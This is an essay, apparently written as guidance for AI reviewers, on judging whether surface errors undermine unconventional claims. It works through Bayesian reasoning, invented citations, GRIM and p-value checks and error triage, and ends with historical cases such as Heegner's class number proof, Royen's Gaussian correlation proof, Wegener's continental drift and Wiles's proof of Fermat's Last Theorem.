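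The signs about content are quick checks of the argument. Aaronson once spent four months proving that a certain kind of algorithm could not exist, and afterwards he didn't need to read papers that claimed to have one before rejecting them. If his theorem is right, no correct paper can contradict it, so the likelihood ratio for that sign is zero. Bad typesetting can never be as decisive. His last sign, that the techniques seem too weak for the problem, is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing what earlier attempts had to overcome, but he says it settles many cases. He also warns that a paper that fails one or more of his tests isn't necessarily wrong.

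Baez's points would mislead anyone who took them literally. Misspelling Einstein's name once adds five points, more than the three for a self-contradiction. Ten such misspellings add 50, as much as a revolutionary theory that predicts nothing. The plumber would get a low score of −1, because he starts at −5 and gets one point for a statement that is widely agreed to be false and three for contradicting himself about the number of homes.

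### A thousand claims

A made-up example shows what a reviewer gains and loses by acting on sloppy presentation. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 unconventional claims are right, and that 80% of the wrong ones and 50% of the right ones are sloppily presented. On average, the sloppy claims would include 796 wrong ones and 2.5 right ones, and the tidy claims would include 199 wrong ones and 2.5 right ones.

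The likelihood ratio for sloppiness is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 0.625, close to the 0.57 from the retracted trials. Sloppiness lowers the chance that a claim is right from 0.5% to about 0.3%, and tidiness raises it to about 1.2%, so the claim is very probably wrong either way.

Rejecting every sloppy claim unread has a much larger effect, saving about 80% of the checks but losing half of the correct claims. When AI checks are cheap, the savings usually don't justify the loss.

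An editor who has time for only 200 checks still has good reason to start with the tidy claims, because 200 of them would include about 2.5 right ones, compared with about 0.6 in 200 sloppy ones. That reason doesn't apply to an AI reviewer that has been given only the plumber's manuscript, because it has no other manuscript to check first.

### Repeated errors and completed checks

If every typo multiplied the odds that a claim is right by 0.625, ten typos would multiply them by 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.009. Odds of 1 to 199 would fall to about 1 to 22,000. This multiplication is valid only if the typos are independent, meaning that one typo doesn't make another more likely, either among right claims or among wrong ones.

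Typos in the same manuscript usually share a cause. Suppose that half of the authors with right claims and 80% of those with wrong claims never proofread, and that these authors always leave at least ten typos while the others leave none. A reviewer who finds one typo then knows that the author doesn't proofread, and the likelihood ratio stays at 0.625 after the next nine. The plumber's misspelling of "corrosion" is an even clearer case, since he made one mistake and repeated it on every page.

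Real discrepancies seem to overlap in a similar way. In Cole and colleagues' sample, 34% of the unretracted reports and 70% of the retracted ones had three or more discrepancies, a ratio of about 0.49. Counting each of three discrepancies separately, at 0.57 each, would have given about 0.19.

Like credentials, a sign of carelessness stops being evidence about a claim once the claim itself has been checked. Suppose the plumber sends his list of homes, which shows 48 visits rather than the 84 in the abstract, and the AI reviewer recalculates every percentage in his table and finds them all correct. If the reviewer still trusts the percentages less because of the slip, it penalises the plumber for a mistake he didn't make. The slip is still a weak reason to wonder whether he counted every leak, because the recalculation didn't test that.

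Cole and colleagues want discrepancies in a trial report to prompt its authors to release the raw data, so that readers can identify honest copying mistakes and the authors can quickly correct them. They advise against discounting a trial once its discrepancies reach a particular number.

### When AI tidies the text

Any author can now have a language model correct the spelling and convert a manuscript to TeX in minutes. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, note that AI tools have especially helped researchers who aren't native English speakers by improving their grammar and translations. The same tools also tidy manuscripts whose claims are wrong.

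The effect of AI tools on the evidence depends on who uses them. The table starts with the rates from the example of 1,000 claims and adds two hypothetical patterns of AI use.

| Sloppy authors who have AI tidy their text | Likelihood ratio for a sloppy manuscript | Likelihood ratio for a tidy manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 75% of those with right claims and 75% of those with wrong claims | 0.63 | 1.1 |
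| 60% of those with right claims and 90% of those with wrong claims | 2.5 | 0.87 |

In the second row, tidiness is almost no evidence that a claim is right. Sloppiness is as strong a sign of a wrong claim as before, but it now appears in only a fifth of wrong claims, so it rarely helps. In the third row, a misspelled manuscript is more likely to be right than a tidy one. This could happen if people who developed a mistaken theory in conversation with a chatbot also had the chatbot write it up, while people like the plumber typed their own. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth, so an AI reviewer shouldn't rely on ratios from papers written before language models.

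### Invented references

Language models also introduce a surface error of their own by citing works that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched research databases for the titles of 111 million references. Ordinary mistakes had always made some titles impossible to find, so they counted only the increase since language models came into use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

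Invented references are a hard case because an author can delete one without changing the argument, yet including it shows that the author didn't check a source. A misspelling, by comparison, shows at most a failure to proofread.

Some of the best-known examples of invented citations come from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection tools, checked 4,841 of these papers. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports at least 100 confirmed invented citations in 51 papers, about 1% of those checked. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports at least 53 affected papers. Each affected paper had passed at least three reviewers.

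The NeurIPS board told Goldman that the content of these papers was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. GPTZero was checking citations, so its count does not show whether the papers' results were wrong.

Other organisers are stricter. ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, decided to reject without review any paper with invented references, because it considers that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. According to 404 Media, Dietterich explained arXiv's one-year suspensions by saying that if authors clearly haven't checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the suspension, arXiv will accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, which could shut out an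 outsider permanently. CERN Courier reports that an algorithm looks for suspect papers and that readers can report others. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that integrity experts doubt arXiv can enforce the rule at scale.

Dietterich's reasoning is too broad for a proof that anyone can check line by line. It is stronger for unverified data, such as the plumber's leak counts. A rule can also be worth having as a deterrent even if most of the papers it affects are sound, but deterrence is irrelevant when an AI reviewer is asked whether a claim is true.

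*machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post about the board's statement, raises the question of what one invented reference shows about the quality of the rest of a paper. Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Invented references therefore tend to accompany other problems, although a moderator's rejection doesn't prove that a claim is wrong.

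Invented references were also more common among authors with few earlier publications and in papers by one author or a small team. So part of their value as a warning is that they indicate inexperience, which a reviewer may already have counted in the starting odds. Most of the growth came from papers in which only a small share of the references were invented. When Zhao and colleagues compared preprints with their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there. A reviewer who treated one such reference as fatal would have to dismiss a good deal of work that has passed peer review.

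Detectors make mistakes too. Sakai and colleagues used software to search 17,842 papers from ACL and related conferences for suspicious references, then checked the results by hand. Of the 2,256 papers with a single suspicious reference, only 123 (about 5%) contained an invented one, compared with 61% of papers with four. A higher count is informative here because the software rarely makes several errors in one paper. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had reported a rate of 17% in 50 surveys of research on language models. The real rate was about 0.14%, and the rest came from faulty extraction of the citations.

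An AI reviewer should therefore search for a suspicious reference before accusing anyone, and tell the author exactly what it couldn't find. Sakai and colleagues add that a false entry may come from Google Scholar or a reference manager, and oppose penalising authors immediately. The metallurgy paper the plumber cites is real and only the year is wrong, but a careless automated check could flag it. If the paper didn't exist, the reviewer would have to find out what he had used it for. He could delete a passing mention of the history of copper pipes. If it was his only source for how the additive reacts with copper, he would have to find another source or rely on his leak counts alone.

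## Sorting errors by whether the conclusion depends on them

What matters about the plumber's citation is what he used it for, and the same is true of any other mistake. A reviewer can find out in six steps:

1. State the main claim in one sentence.
2. List the conclusions it rests on, the results behind each conclusion, and the methods that produced those results.
3. Confirm that each suspected error is real, and attach it to the item on the list that it affects.
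4. Correct it in the most plausible way, which may not be the way that suits the author best.
5. Check whether the main claim still follows.
6. Label the error surface, repairable or critical. If plausible corrections lead to different labels and nothing in the manuscript decides between them, label it undetermined.

The plumber's mismatch between 84 and 48 homes, for example, stays undetermined until he accounts for the other 36.

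Confirming the error is especially important when the author is an outsider, whose notation may be unusual. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263. In one false alarm, the checker flagged a paper for using Z for a list of probabilities, probably because most authors write p, even though the paper defined Z precisely. Another false alarm arose because the software that converted the PDF to text had dropped a square root.

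Reviewers who judge severity by impression also disagree. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the experts called 86 substantive and the checker called 76 substantive, but only 62 were on both lists. Bianchi and colleagues count a mistake as substantive if it could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. A narrower question is whether the main claim depends on the mistake, and two reviewers can compare their answers to it step by step.

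### A definition of soundness

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, offer a formal version of the list in step 2, which they wrote to test whether AI reviewers notice broken reasoning. They divide an empirical paper into four parts. The method is the experimental set-up, the results are what it produced, the conclusions are what the authors infer from the results, and a finding is the contribution to knowledge that they claim. Each part has to support the next:

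- A finding f is sound if and only if every conclusion in C(f) is sound and together they support f.
- A conclusion c is sound if and only if every result in R(c) is sound and together they support c.
- A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

C(f) is the set of conclusions that finding f depends on, and R(c) is the set of results that conclusion c depends on. A paper is sound only if all its findings are sound.

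The word "together" covers a fault that a search for mistakes can miss. Suppose the plumber counted every leak correctly and homes with the additive do leak more. To show that the additive causes the leaks, he must also rule out other explanations, such as older pipes in those homes. If he never considered their age, every sentence in his paper could be true and his conclusion would still lack support. Dycke and Gurevych call this over-claiming.

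They also point out that a reviewer needs background knowledge mainly to judge the method. The reviewer can check whether the results support the conclusions, and whether the conclusions support the finding, mostly from the paper itself. An AI reviewer can therefore do much of the review even when a claim conflicts with everything it has learned about the subject.

The definition assumes that C(f) and R(c) contain only what is necessary, so a single unsound result leaves the finding unsupported. This is too strict, because authors often offer more support than they need. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (Park, 2026) proposes recording whether premises work jointly or belong to alternative proofs. If the plumber had also shown in a laboratory that the additive corrodes copper, a fatal error in his leak counts would not affect the laboratory evidence. A reviewer should mark such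 alternatives on the list before deciding that an error is critical.

### A trial with five mistakes

Suppose a herbalist recruits 60 poor sleepers. Each evening for two weeks, 30 drink her tea and 30 drink hot water. Each person then rates their sleep with a whole number from 1 to 5. She reports a mean of 3.45 for the tea group (standard deviation 1.18) and 2.90 for the water group (standard deviation 1.16), with a test result of t(58) = 1.80, p = .04. Here 58 is the number of people minus two, and t is the difference between the means divided by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. Because p is below the conventional limit of .05, she concludes that the tea improves sleep.

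Her manuscript contains five mistakes. She misspells the name of a researcher she cites and gives the wrong year for another paper. She reports 60 participants in the text, but the total in the table is 59. The mean of 3.45 is impossible for 30 people, and the p-value does not match the t-statistic.

The name and the year are surface errors because correcting them changes no number and removes no evidence. The other three look just as trivial, since each could be a slip of one or two digits.

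#### The impossible mean

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, describe a simple way to catch such a mean (GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"). Thirty whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 103 gives a mean of 3.43 and a total of 104 gives 3.47, so no total gives 3.45. To run the test, a reviewer multiplies the reported mean by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people again and compares the answer with the reported mean:

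3.45 × 30 = 103.5, which rounds to 104, and 104 / 30 = 3.47, not 3.45

With 30 people, a mean can end in only 30 of the 100 two-digit decimals, so the test would catch about 70% of randomly mistyped means. It catches fewer as the group grows, and almost none once the group reaches 100 people.

The test shows that there is an error but not what caused it. The herbalist may have mistyped 3.43 or 3.47, which would be a surface error. Or the tea group may have had only 29 ratings, since 100 / 29 = 3.45. That would also explain the total of 59 in the table. The match is only suggestive, because a randomly mistyped mean would fit a group of 29 about 29% of the time.

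There may also be no error in the mean. If each person's rating were the average of two whole-number questions, the group would have given 60 answers, and 207 / 60 is exactly 3.45. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a real dispute of this kind, over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several means that seemed impossible. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible.

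Brown and Heathers tried the test on 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible mean in 36. They obtained data or details for nine of the articles and confirmed reporting errors in all nine. One author had left several people out of the analysis but still counted them in the stated number of participants. Another had used a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells, so the mean of one group became a data point in the other. The errors ranged from inconsequential to serious enough that Brown and Heathers thought the journal had good reason to retract one article. An impossible mean is therefore a reason to ask for the data, but by itself it is weak evidence of how serious the problem is.

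#### The p-value

With 58 degrees of freedom, a t of 1.80 gives a p-value of about .08 in a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction. A one-sided test counts only differences in favour of the tea, so its p-value is half as large, about .04.

The program statcheck would flag the mismatch. Nuijten and colleagues explain that it assumes a two-sided test and allows for rounding. It accepts a one-sided value only if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears somewhere in the article, and the herbalist uses none of these terms. Because the recalculated p-value is on the other side of .05, statcheck would classify the mismatch as a gross inconsistency.

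Nuijten and colleagues add that it is often impossible to tell which number is wrong without the raw data. The herbalist might have mistyped the t, since a t of 2.10 would give a two-sided p-value of .04. But she also reported a difference between the means of 0.55, and her standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.305, so t is about 1.80. The t she reported is therefore right, and her p-value is almost certainly one-sided.

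If she chose a one-sided test before she saw any ratings, she only forgot to mention it, and the result meets her own standard. If she chose it afterwards because the two-sided result was disappointing, the correct p-value is .08. That is too weak to support her claim that the tea improves sleep, so the error is critical for that claim. It doesn't show that the tea is useless, and she could still say that the trial hints at a benefit.

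#### The missing participant

If one tea drinker's rating is missing, her means and standard deviations are enough to work out what the test would have shown with that rating included:

| Missing rating | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .069 | .138 |
| 2 | .052 | .104 |
| 3 | .040 | .080 |
| 4 | .032 | .064 |
| 5 | .026 | .053 |

With a two-sided test, no rating from the missing sixtieth person could bring the p-value below .05, so her absence doesn't affect the verdict. With a one-sided test, a rating of 1 or 2 would push it above .05, so it matters whether she moved house or gave up because the tea kept her awake. We can't tell whether the conclusion depends on each of the three errors until the herbalist explains how she chose the test and what happened to the sixtieth person.

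### A proof with four mistakes

Suppose an amateur mathematician claims that infinitely many primes have the form f(n) = n² + n + 41, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on. His proof relies on two smaller results, or lemmas. Lemma 1 is that f never takes the same value at two different integers. Lemma 2 is that f(n) is prime for every n from 0 upwards. If both are true, f takes infinitely many values, all of them prime, so the theorem follows.

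The proof of Lemma 2 starts using g(n) without defining g. Every line makes sense if g means f, so this is a surface error.

In the proof of Lemma 1 he writes

f(a) − f(b) = (b − a)(a + b + 1)

where the first bracket should be (a − b). On the next line he makes the opposite slip and writes (a − b) again, so the two mistakes cancel. This is also a surface error, provided that nothing else in the proof uses the faulty line.

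Lemma 1 is false, because f(0) and f(−1) are both 41. But the theorem uses only n ≥ 0, where a + b + 1 is never zero, so f(a) = f(b) only if a = b. Adding "for n ≥ 0" to the lemma fixes the error.

Lemma 2 is true for every n from 0 to 39, which is probably why he believed it, but f(40) is 1,681, or 41 × 41. The theorem doesn't need f(n) to be prime every time, so a reviewer might try to weaken the lemma to "f(n) is prime for infinitely many n". That just restates the theorem, and he has given no argument for it, so the error is critical.

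The failure at 40 does not show that the theorem is false, because f could still produce infinitely many primes. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport apologises for having blurred, in his talks, the distinction between an incorrect proof and an incorrect theorem. He had said that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems, but his evidence covered papers with either incorrect proofs or incorrect theorems. The reviewer should tell the amateur that he has not proved his theorem but has shown that at least 40 primes have this form.

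### Small slips and large repairs in real proofs

Professional mathematicians make mistakes like the one in Lemma 1. While translating one of his own papers into Lean, Tao (2023) found that an expression in it became infinite when n = 3 and k = 2. The problem affected only small values of n, which he could handle directly, so he fixed the argument by changing some constants. The AI agents in *LeanMarathon* repaired the faulty Erdős proof by weakening a lemma to allow one exception.

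The size of an error on the page is a poor guide to its importance. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that the AI system AlphaProof proved very quickly. The formal version used whole-number division, in which 3/2 equals 1, so the term n^(3/2) became n and AlphaProof proved a different inequality from the one intended.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE*, found a similar problem in a published proof in quantum complexity theory. A typographical error had changed a condition to k ≥ md, but a later step needed k ≥ 400md. They also corrected several error bounds and added boundary cases that the original paper had left out. These errors were repairable because the theorem's conclusion was unchanged under the corrected conditions, but the theorem as printed allowed cases that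 its proof did not cover.

That theorem exists because an earlier proof about a similar test had a more serious error, a gap that affected four later results. Researchers replaced the test with a weaker one, which was enough to recover two of the four. An error can therefore be repairable for one claim and critical for another that relies on the same step, so a reviewer should always say which claim a label refers to.

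Most errors in proofs seem to be mild. In an email exchange with Paulson, a fellow specialist in computer-checked proof, Eberl says that translating almost any non-trivial proof into a form a computer can check will uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and that most are easy to fix. He also describes one that was harder to fix, where the solution was to prove a stronger statement by a much more complicated argument.

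### Keeping one slip from spreading

An AI reviewer can find a real error and still exaggerate its effect. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that when a geometry solution had a valid approach but a mislabelled point, an AI grader called ProofGrader treated every later statement about angles and lines as unproved. The grader could also penalise one flaw twice, by withholding credit for the affected steps and then deducting marks for a "major error".

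*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by dividing a proof into modules. A language model rewrites the proof so that each module has its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. A mislabelled point should therefore produce only one error report, in the module where it occurs. In a separate step, a model sorts through all the reports to separate the errors that matter from typos and harmless ambiguities.

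Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. It found clearly more of the errors than a model that read each proof as a whole, and raised fewer complaints that matched no known error. The main danger is that the rewriting may add a mistake or remove one unnoticed, so they have a model compare the new version with the original and fix any differences.

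### How much charity to allow

Reviewers differ over how much to correct an author's errors before judging the claim. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs an AI grader to mark a proof incorrect if it needs any specific repair, such as adding a missing case. That rule is reasonable for an exam, which tests whether the student wrote a complete proof. But reviewers who used it to decide whether a theorem is true would reject both Tao's paper and the proof that Lu and colleagues corrected. Mathematicians made a similar mistake with Kurt Heegner's 1952 proof in number theory, which they long dismissed over a gap that turned out to be small.

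Too much charity is just as misleading. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), an AI grader used two templates, 16 times each, to mark a solution that a human had given 1 point out of 7. With the "blind" template, the AI grader gave it 2.94 on average and flagged a key inequality as lacking a clear derivation. With the "full" template, it gave 7 every time and called the same inequality "clear and valid". The step was missing from the solution, so by giving it 7, the grader credited the author with work that was not on the page.

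A repaired argument is still the author's if the repair uses only what the manuscript contains and facts any specialist would grant. Restricting Lemma 1 to n ≥ 0 clearly qualifies. If the reviewer has to supply a new idea, the result is a new argument. To test a repair, the reviewer can delete the author's faulty step and everything that leads up to it. If the reviewer's version still works, it never depended on the author's reasoning. *ProofFlow* (2025) describes AI provers that take this kind of shortcut when they translate a proof into formal language. They prove the theorem validly but skip the original steps, so their success does not show that those steps were right.

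A reviewer who finds a new argument should report it separately from the assessment of the original one. If an AI reviewer proved that f produces infinitely many primes, the amateur's claim would be right, but his proof would still contain a critical error. The new proof would answer a user who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a journal deciding whether to publish the amateur's proof would need to know about the error. Park recommends keeping a proposed repair apart from the original argument until someone has justified the revised proof. Similarly, Lu and colleagues had their AI agents record each suspected gap with the paper's claim, the obstacle, a proposed correction and its effect on later results. People then decided whether to change the paper.

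An AI reviewer's repairs can also be wrong. Bianchi and colleagues had their checker suggest fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes. It produced 207 fixes, and human experts judged 157 of them (76%) correct. For the other 33 mistakes, it returned "No immediate fix", which Bianchi and colleagues regard as a possible sign of a serious problem.

Failing to find a repair doesn't prove that none exists. When *Goedel-Architect* (2026), a system that proves theorems in Lean, cannot prove a lemma, it records either that the lemma is false or that it seems true but was too hard to prove from the available steps. An AI reviewer should make the same distinction. The value of f(40) shows that Lemma 2 is false, but if the reviewer had only failed to prove it, the right label would have been "undetermined."

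### When to ask the author

Asking the author is worthwhile when plausible corrections lead to different labels and the author probably knows which one is right. The reviewer doesn't need to ask the amateur about f(40), because it can check the value with one line of arithmetic. But only the herbalist knows when she chose a one-sided test. A reviewer that guesses may endorse an unsupported claim by assuming she planned the test, or dismiss a sound result over a missing word by assuming she didn't.

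The wording of the question matters because the herbalist has an interest in the answer. If the reviewer asks "Did you plan a one-sided test?", she can tell which reply would save her result. The reviewer should instead ask how she chose the test and whether she wrote anything down before the trial began, since a dated plan is stronger evidence than her memory. The reviewer should also ask for all the ratings and why any are missing, without mentioning that a low rating could change the outcome.

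If the herbalist doesn't reply, the reviewer can still give a conditional answer. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recommends this for impossible means, which reviewers should call inconsistent only if the scores were whole numbers and the group size is correct. Here, the reviewer could say that the herbalist's result meets her standard if she planned a one-sided test and the missing rating was at least 3, and that otherwise the trial does not establish that the tea improves sleep.

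## Cases where flawed or odd-looking work was right, and where it was wrong

Reviewers seldom find out whether they were right to call an error repairable or critical. Old disputes are more informative because later work has settled them. In many of these disputes, specialists first had to decide whether to read an odd-looking claim closely enough to find its errors.

### Heegner's class number proof

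Kurt Heegner's 1952 paper answered a question that Carl Friedrich Gauss had raised in 1801. An ordinary whole number splits into primes in only one way. This rule can fail in larger number systems that include the square root of a negative number. With √−5 included, for example,

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

and none of these four factors splits any further. The *class number* of a system measures how badly the rule fails, and a class number of one means that it holds. Gauss found nine systems with class number one, which use the square roots of −1, −2, −3, −7, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163. He conjectured that there were no others.

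*Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields* (Goldfeld, 1985) begins its history with formulas that produce long runs of primes. One is n² + n + 41, the formula in the amateur's failed proof. Its run of 40 primes reflects the last number on Gauss's list, −163, which is the formula's discriminant (1 − 4 × 41). By 1934 mathematicians had proved that at most one system could exist beyond the known nine, but they couldn't rule out that tenth one.

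Heegner showed that every system in the hard part of the problem gives a whole-number solution of

y² = 2x(x³ + 1)

He then found all the solutions. There are six, one each for x = −1 and x = 0 and two each for x = 1 and x = 2, where y can be positive or negative. These match six of Gauss's nine systems, which leaves no solution for a tenth. The other three systems need only a short separate argument.

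Bruno Schoeneberg reviewed *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952) for a German reviewing journal in 1954 and wrote that he could not understand the proofs in several places. The journal's successor commissioned a second review, published in 2011, from Patterson, who concludes that neither Schoeneberg nor the reviewer for a rival publication had made much effort to follow the argument.

Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls that specialists commonly alleged a more specific fault, that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture by Heinrich Weber about the values of a certain function. Stark calls this "absolutely false" for the class number proof. Heegner did use Weber's conjecture, but in parts of the paper unrelated to that proof.

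Heegner's proof does leave a step unexplained. He states that two of his functions take whole-number values where he needs them to, and he seems to suggest that this follows from general theory. According to Patterson's review, these functions are the main obstacle for readers. In the late 1960s Bryan Birch, Max Deuring and Harold Stark showed that another argument avoids the need to analyse them. The missing explanation, if it counts as an error at all, was repairable.

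Nobody did this work until others had proved the theorem. Stark came across Heegner's paper in 1963 as a doctoral student, and participants at a conference that year repeated the view that it was wrong. Heegner died in early 1965, and Alan Baker and Stark independently solved the problem in 1966. Stark's paper referred to Heegner's, and specialists then went back to Heegner's paper. Birch, who had been told that it was wrong, says in *Heegner Points* (2004) that he had to read Weber's algebra textbook first, without good German, and that by the end of 1967 he had decided Heegner was right.

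Birch describes Heegner's style as "amateurish and rather mystical" and is not surprised that nobody tried very hard to understand him. Readers also had a better reason for doubt. According to Patterson's review, Heegner was the first to use the full force of Weber's theory to solve an open problem, so a mistake in the theory could have ruined his proof. The theory did contain mistakes. *On the History of Hilbert's Twelfth Problem* (Schappacher, 1998) describes a false conjecture by David Hilbert in the same area, which went uncorrected for 14 years because of his authority. A careful reviewer in 1952 could have written that Heegner's proof depended on results that needed rechecking, so that the next reader knew what to check. Calling the proof "incomprehensible" or "wrong" instead gave people a reason not to examine it.

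Popular accounts still blame Heegner for the rejection of his work. PlanetMath's *Kurt Heegner*, for example, says that mathematicians rejected it mainly because of mistakes that Stark later showed how to fix, and that Stark's own proof was more or less equivalent. Stark agrees that both papers arrive at the same equations, but he invites anyone who thinks the proofs are the same to read them both. Accounts of Heegner's life also differ. PlanetMath calls him a high school teacher, and Birch says he held a minor post at a school in East Berlin. Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, instead describes him as a private scholar who worked on electronics and mathematics, and says that imaginative stories took the place of missing facts.

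### Royen's proof in Microsoft Word

Thomas Royen was a retired statistician of 67 when he proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in July 2014. Suppose that people's heights and weights follow a joint bell curve, and that 95% of people fall in a range of heights centred on the average and 95% in a similar range of weights. If height and weight were unrelated, 90.25% of people would fall in both ranges (0.95 × 0.95). The inequality says that any relation between the two can only raise that figure. The general form covers any number of dimensions:

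μ(K ∩ L) ≥ μ(K) × μ(L)

Here μ is the probability under a bell curve centred on zero, K and L are convex shapes symmetric about zero, and K ∩ L is their overlap. Statisticians had conjectured versions of this since the 1950s.

Royen multiplied the correlations between the two groups of measurements by a number that rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the groups are independent, so the probability of falling in both ranges is the product on the right. At 1 it is the probability on the left. He showed that this probability's rate of change is never negative as the number rises, so the left side can't be smaller than the right. In *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture*, Royen (2014) calls the proof, which takes a few pages, "comparatively short".

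Details in Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) suggest that experts ignored Royen's proof for some reason other than the usual explanation, that he typed it in Word. Royen sent the Word version to Donald Richards, a statistician who had worked on the problem for 30 years, and Richards knew at once that it was right. Richards then helped him retype it in LaTeX, which removed the most visible oddity without changing the content, but other experts they contacted still seemed dismissive.

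Other signs probably did more harm. People had announced false proofs of the inequality for decades. Royen, who had no career to advance, also skipped the leading journals and published in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*. Few experts knew the journal, and it listed him as an editor. None of this affects whether the proof is valid, but it made the proof seem not worth reading.

In 2015, Bo'az Klartag, an expert in convex geometry, received three supposed proofs of the Gaussian correlation inequality in one email. He checked one, found a mistake, and set aside the other two, including Royen's, for lack of time. The mistake was some evidence of how often such claims fail, but it had no bearing on the steps in Royen's argument. Length would have been a better guide to what to read first. *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (Latała and Matlak, 2015) describes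 two rival attempts as very long and difficult to check, and reports that the first version of one depended on a false lemma. Royen's proof was a few pages of classical techniques and would have taken far less time to check, so it was worth reading even if it was unlikely to be right.

Latała and Matlak did the most to settle the matter. They found Royen's paper "not too easy to follow", because he proved a more general result and left some calculations to the reader. They restricted the proof to the bell-curve case, reorganised it and added the missing details. Even so, in 2017 Quanta Magazine found a statistician who hadn't heard that anyone had proved the inequality.

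Their own paper contains a slip that would look terrible in an outsider's manuscript. The abstract says that K and L must be convex, but the main theorem leaves out this condition and is false without it. For example, let K be the numbers from −1 to 1, and L all the numbers at least 2 away from zero. Both sets are symmetric, but they don't overlap, so the left side of the inequality is zero and the right side is positive. The proof uses convex sets, so adding one word fixes the statement, and a reviewer who stopped at the counterexample would have rejected a correct proof.

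### Wegener's continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, rock formations that continue on the other side of an ocean, and fossils of the same land plants and animals on continents now far apart. Traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now warm also made more sense if those places had once lain together near the South Pole.

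Wegener was wrong about the cause and speed of continental drift. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year, when the true rate is about two centimetres. Errors in early longitude measurements misled him, as did his geological view that Greenland and Europe had separated within the last 100,000 years. They began to separate more than 50 million years ago.

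The claim that the continents have moved doesn't depend on either mistake. Another force might move them even if the proposed one can't, and the fossils would be in the same places at either speed. Jeffreys's calculation does refute the separate claim that tides drive the continents. Reviewers needed to judge the two claims separately, but many critics treated them as one.

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes finds that American geologists objected largely to Wegener's way of working, which looked to them like collecting evidence for a conclusion he had already reached. She argues that his lack of a mechanism, the reason given in popular accounts, can't be the main reason geologists rejected drift. They had accepted other phenomena, such as ice ages, before anyone could explain them, and by the end of the 1920s Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow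 currents of hot rock inside the Earth could carry continents. Some geologists in the southern hemisphere, who knew the matching rocks at first hand, supported Wegener.

Most scientists were persuaded by evidence that Wegener never had. In the 1950s, the magnetism of old rocks showed that continents had changed position relative to the poles. In the 1960s, surveys found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, where new sea floor forms and spreads outwards. Drift became part of plate tectonics, which replaced Wegener's picture of continents ploughing through the ocean floor. So the sceptics of the 1920s were right to call the case unproven, but those who called drift impossible claimed more than Jeffreys's calculation could support.

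### Wiles's gap

Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Earlier work had shown that the theorem would follow if a large family of equations, the semistable elliptic curves, had a property called modularity. Wiles reduced the question to bounding the size of an algebraic object, but his method for calculating the bound turned out not to work.

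Without the bound, the manuscript did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, although much of the rest was sound and valuable. In late 1993 the error was critical because nobody knew how to fix it.

The journal had divided the long manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, spent the summer on a single chapter and sent Wiles a question whenever he couldn't follow a step. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly, but one exposed the gap in the proof. He acknowledged the problem publicly in December and worked on it with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he saw that an approach he had abandoned could replace the failed calculation. The two papers that complete the proof appeared in 1995.

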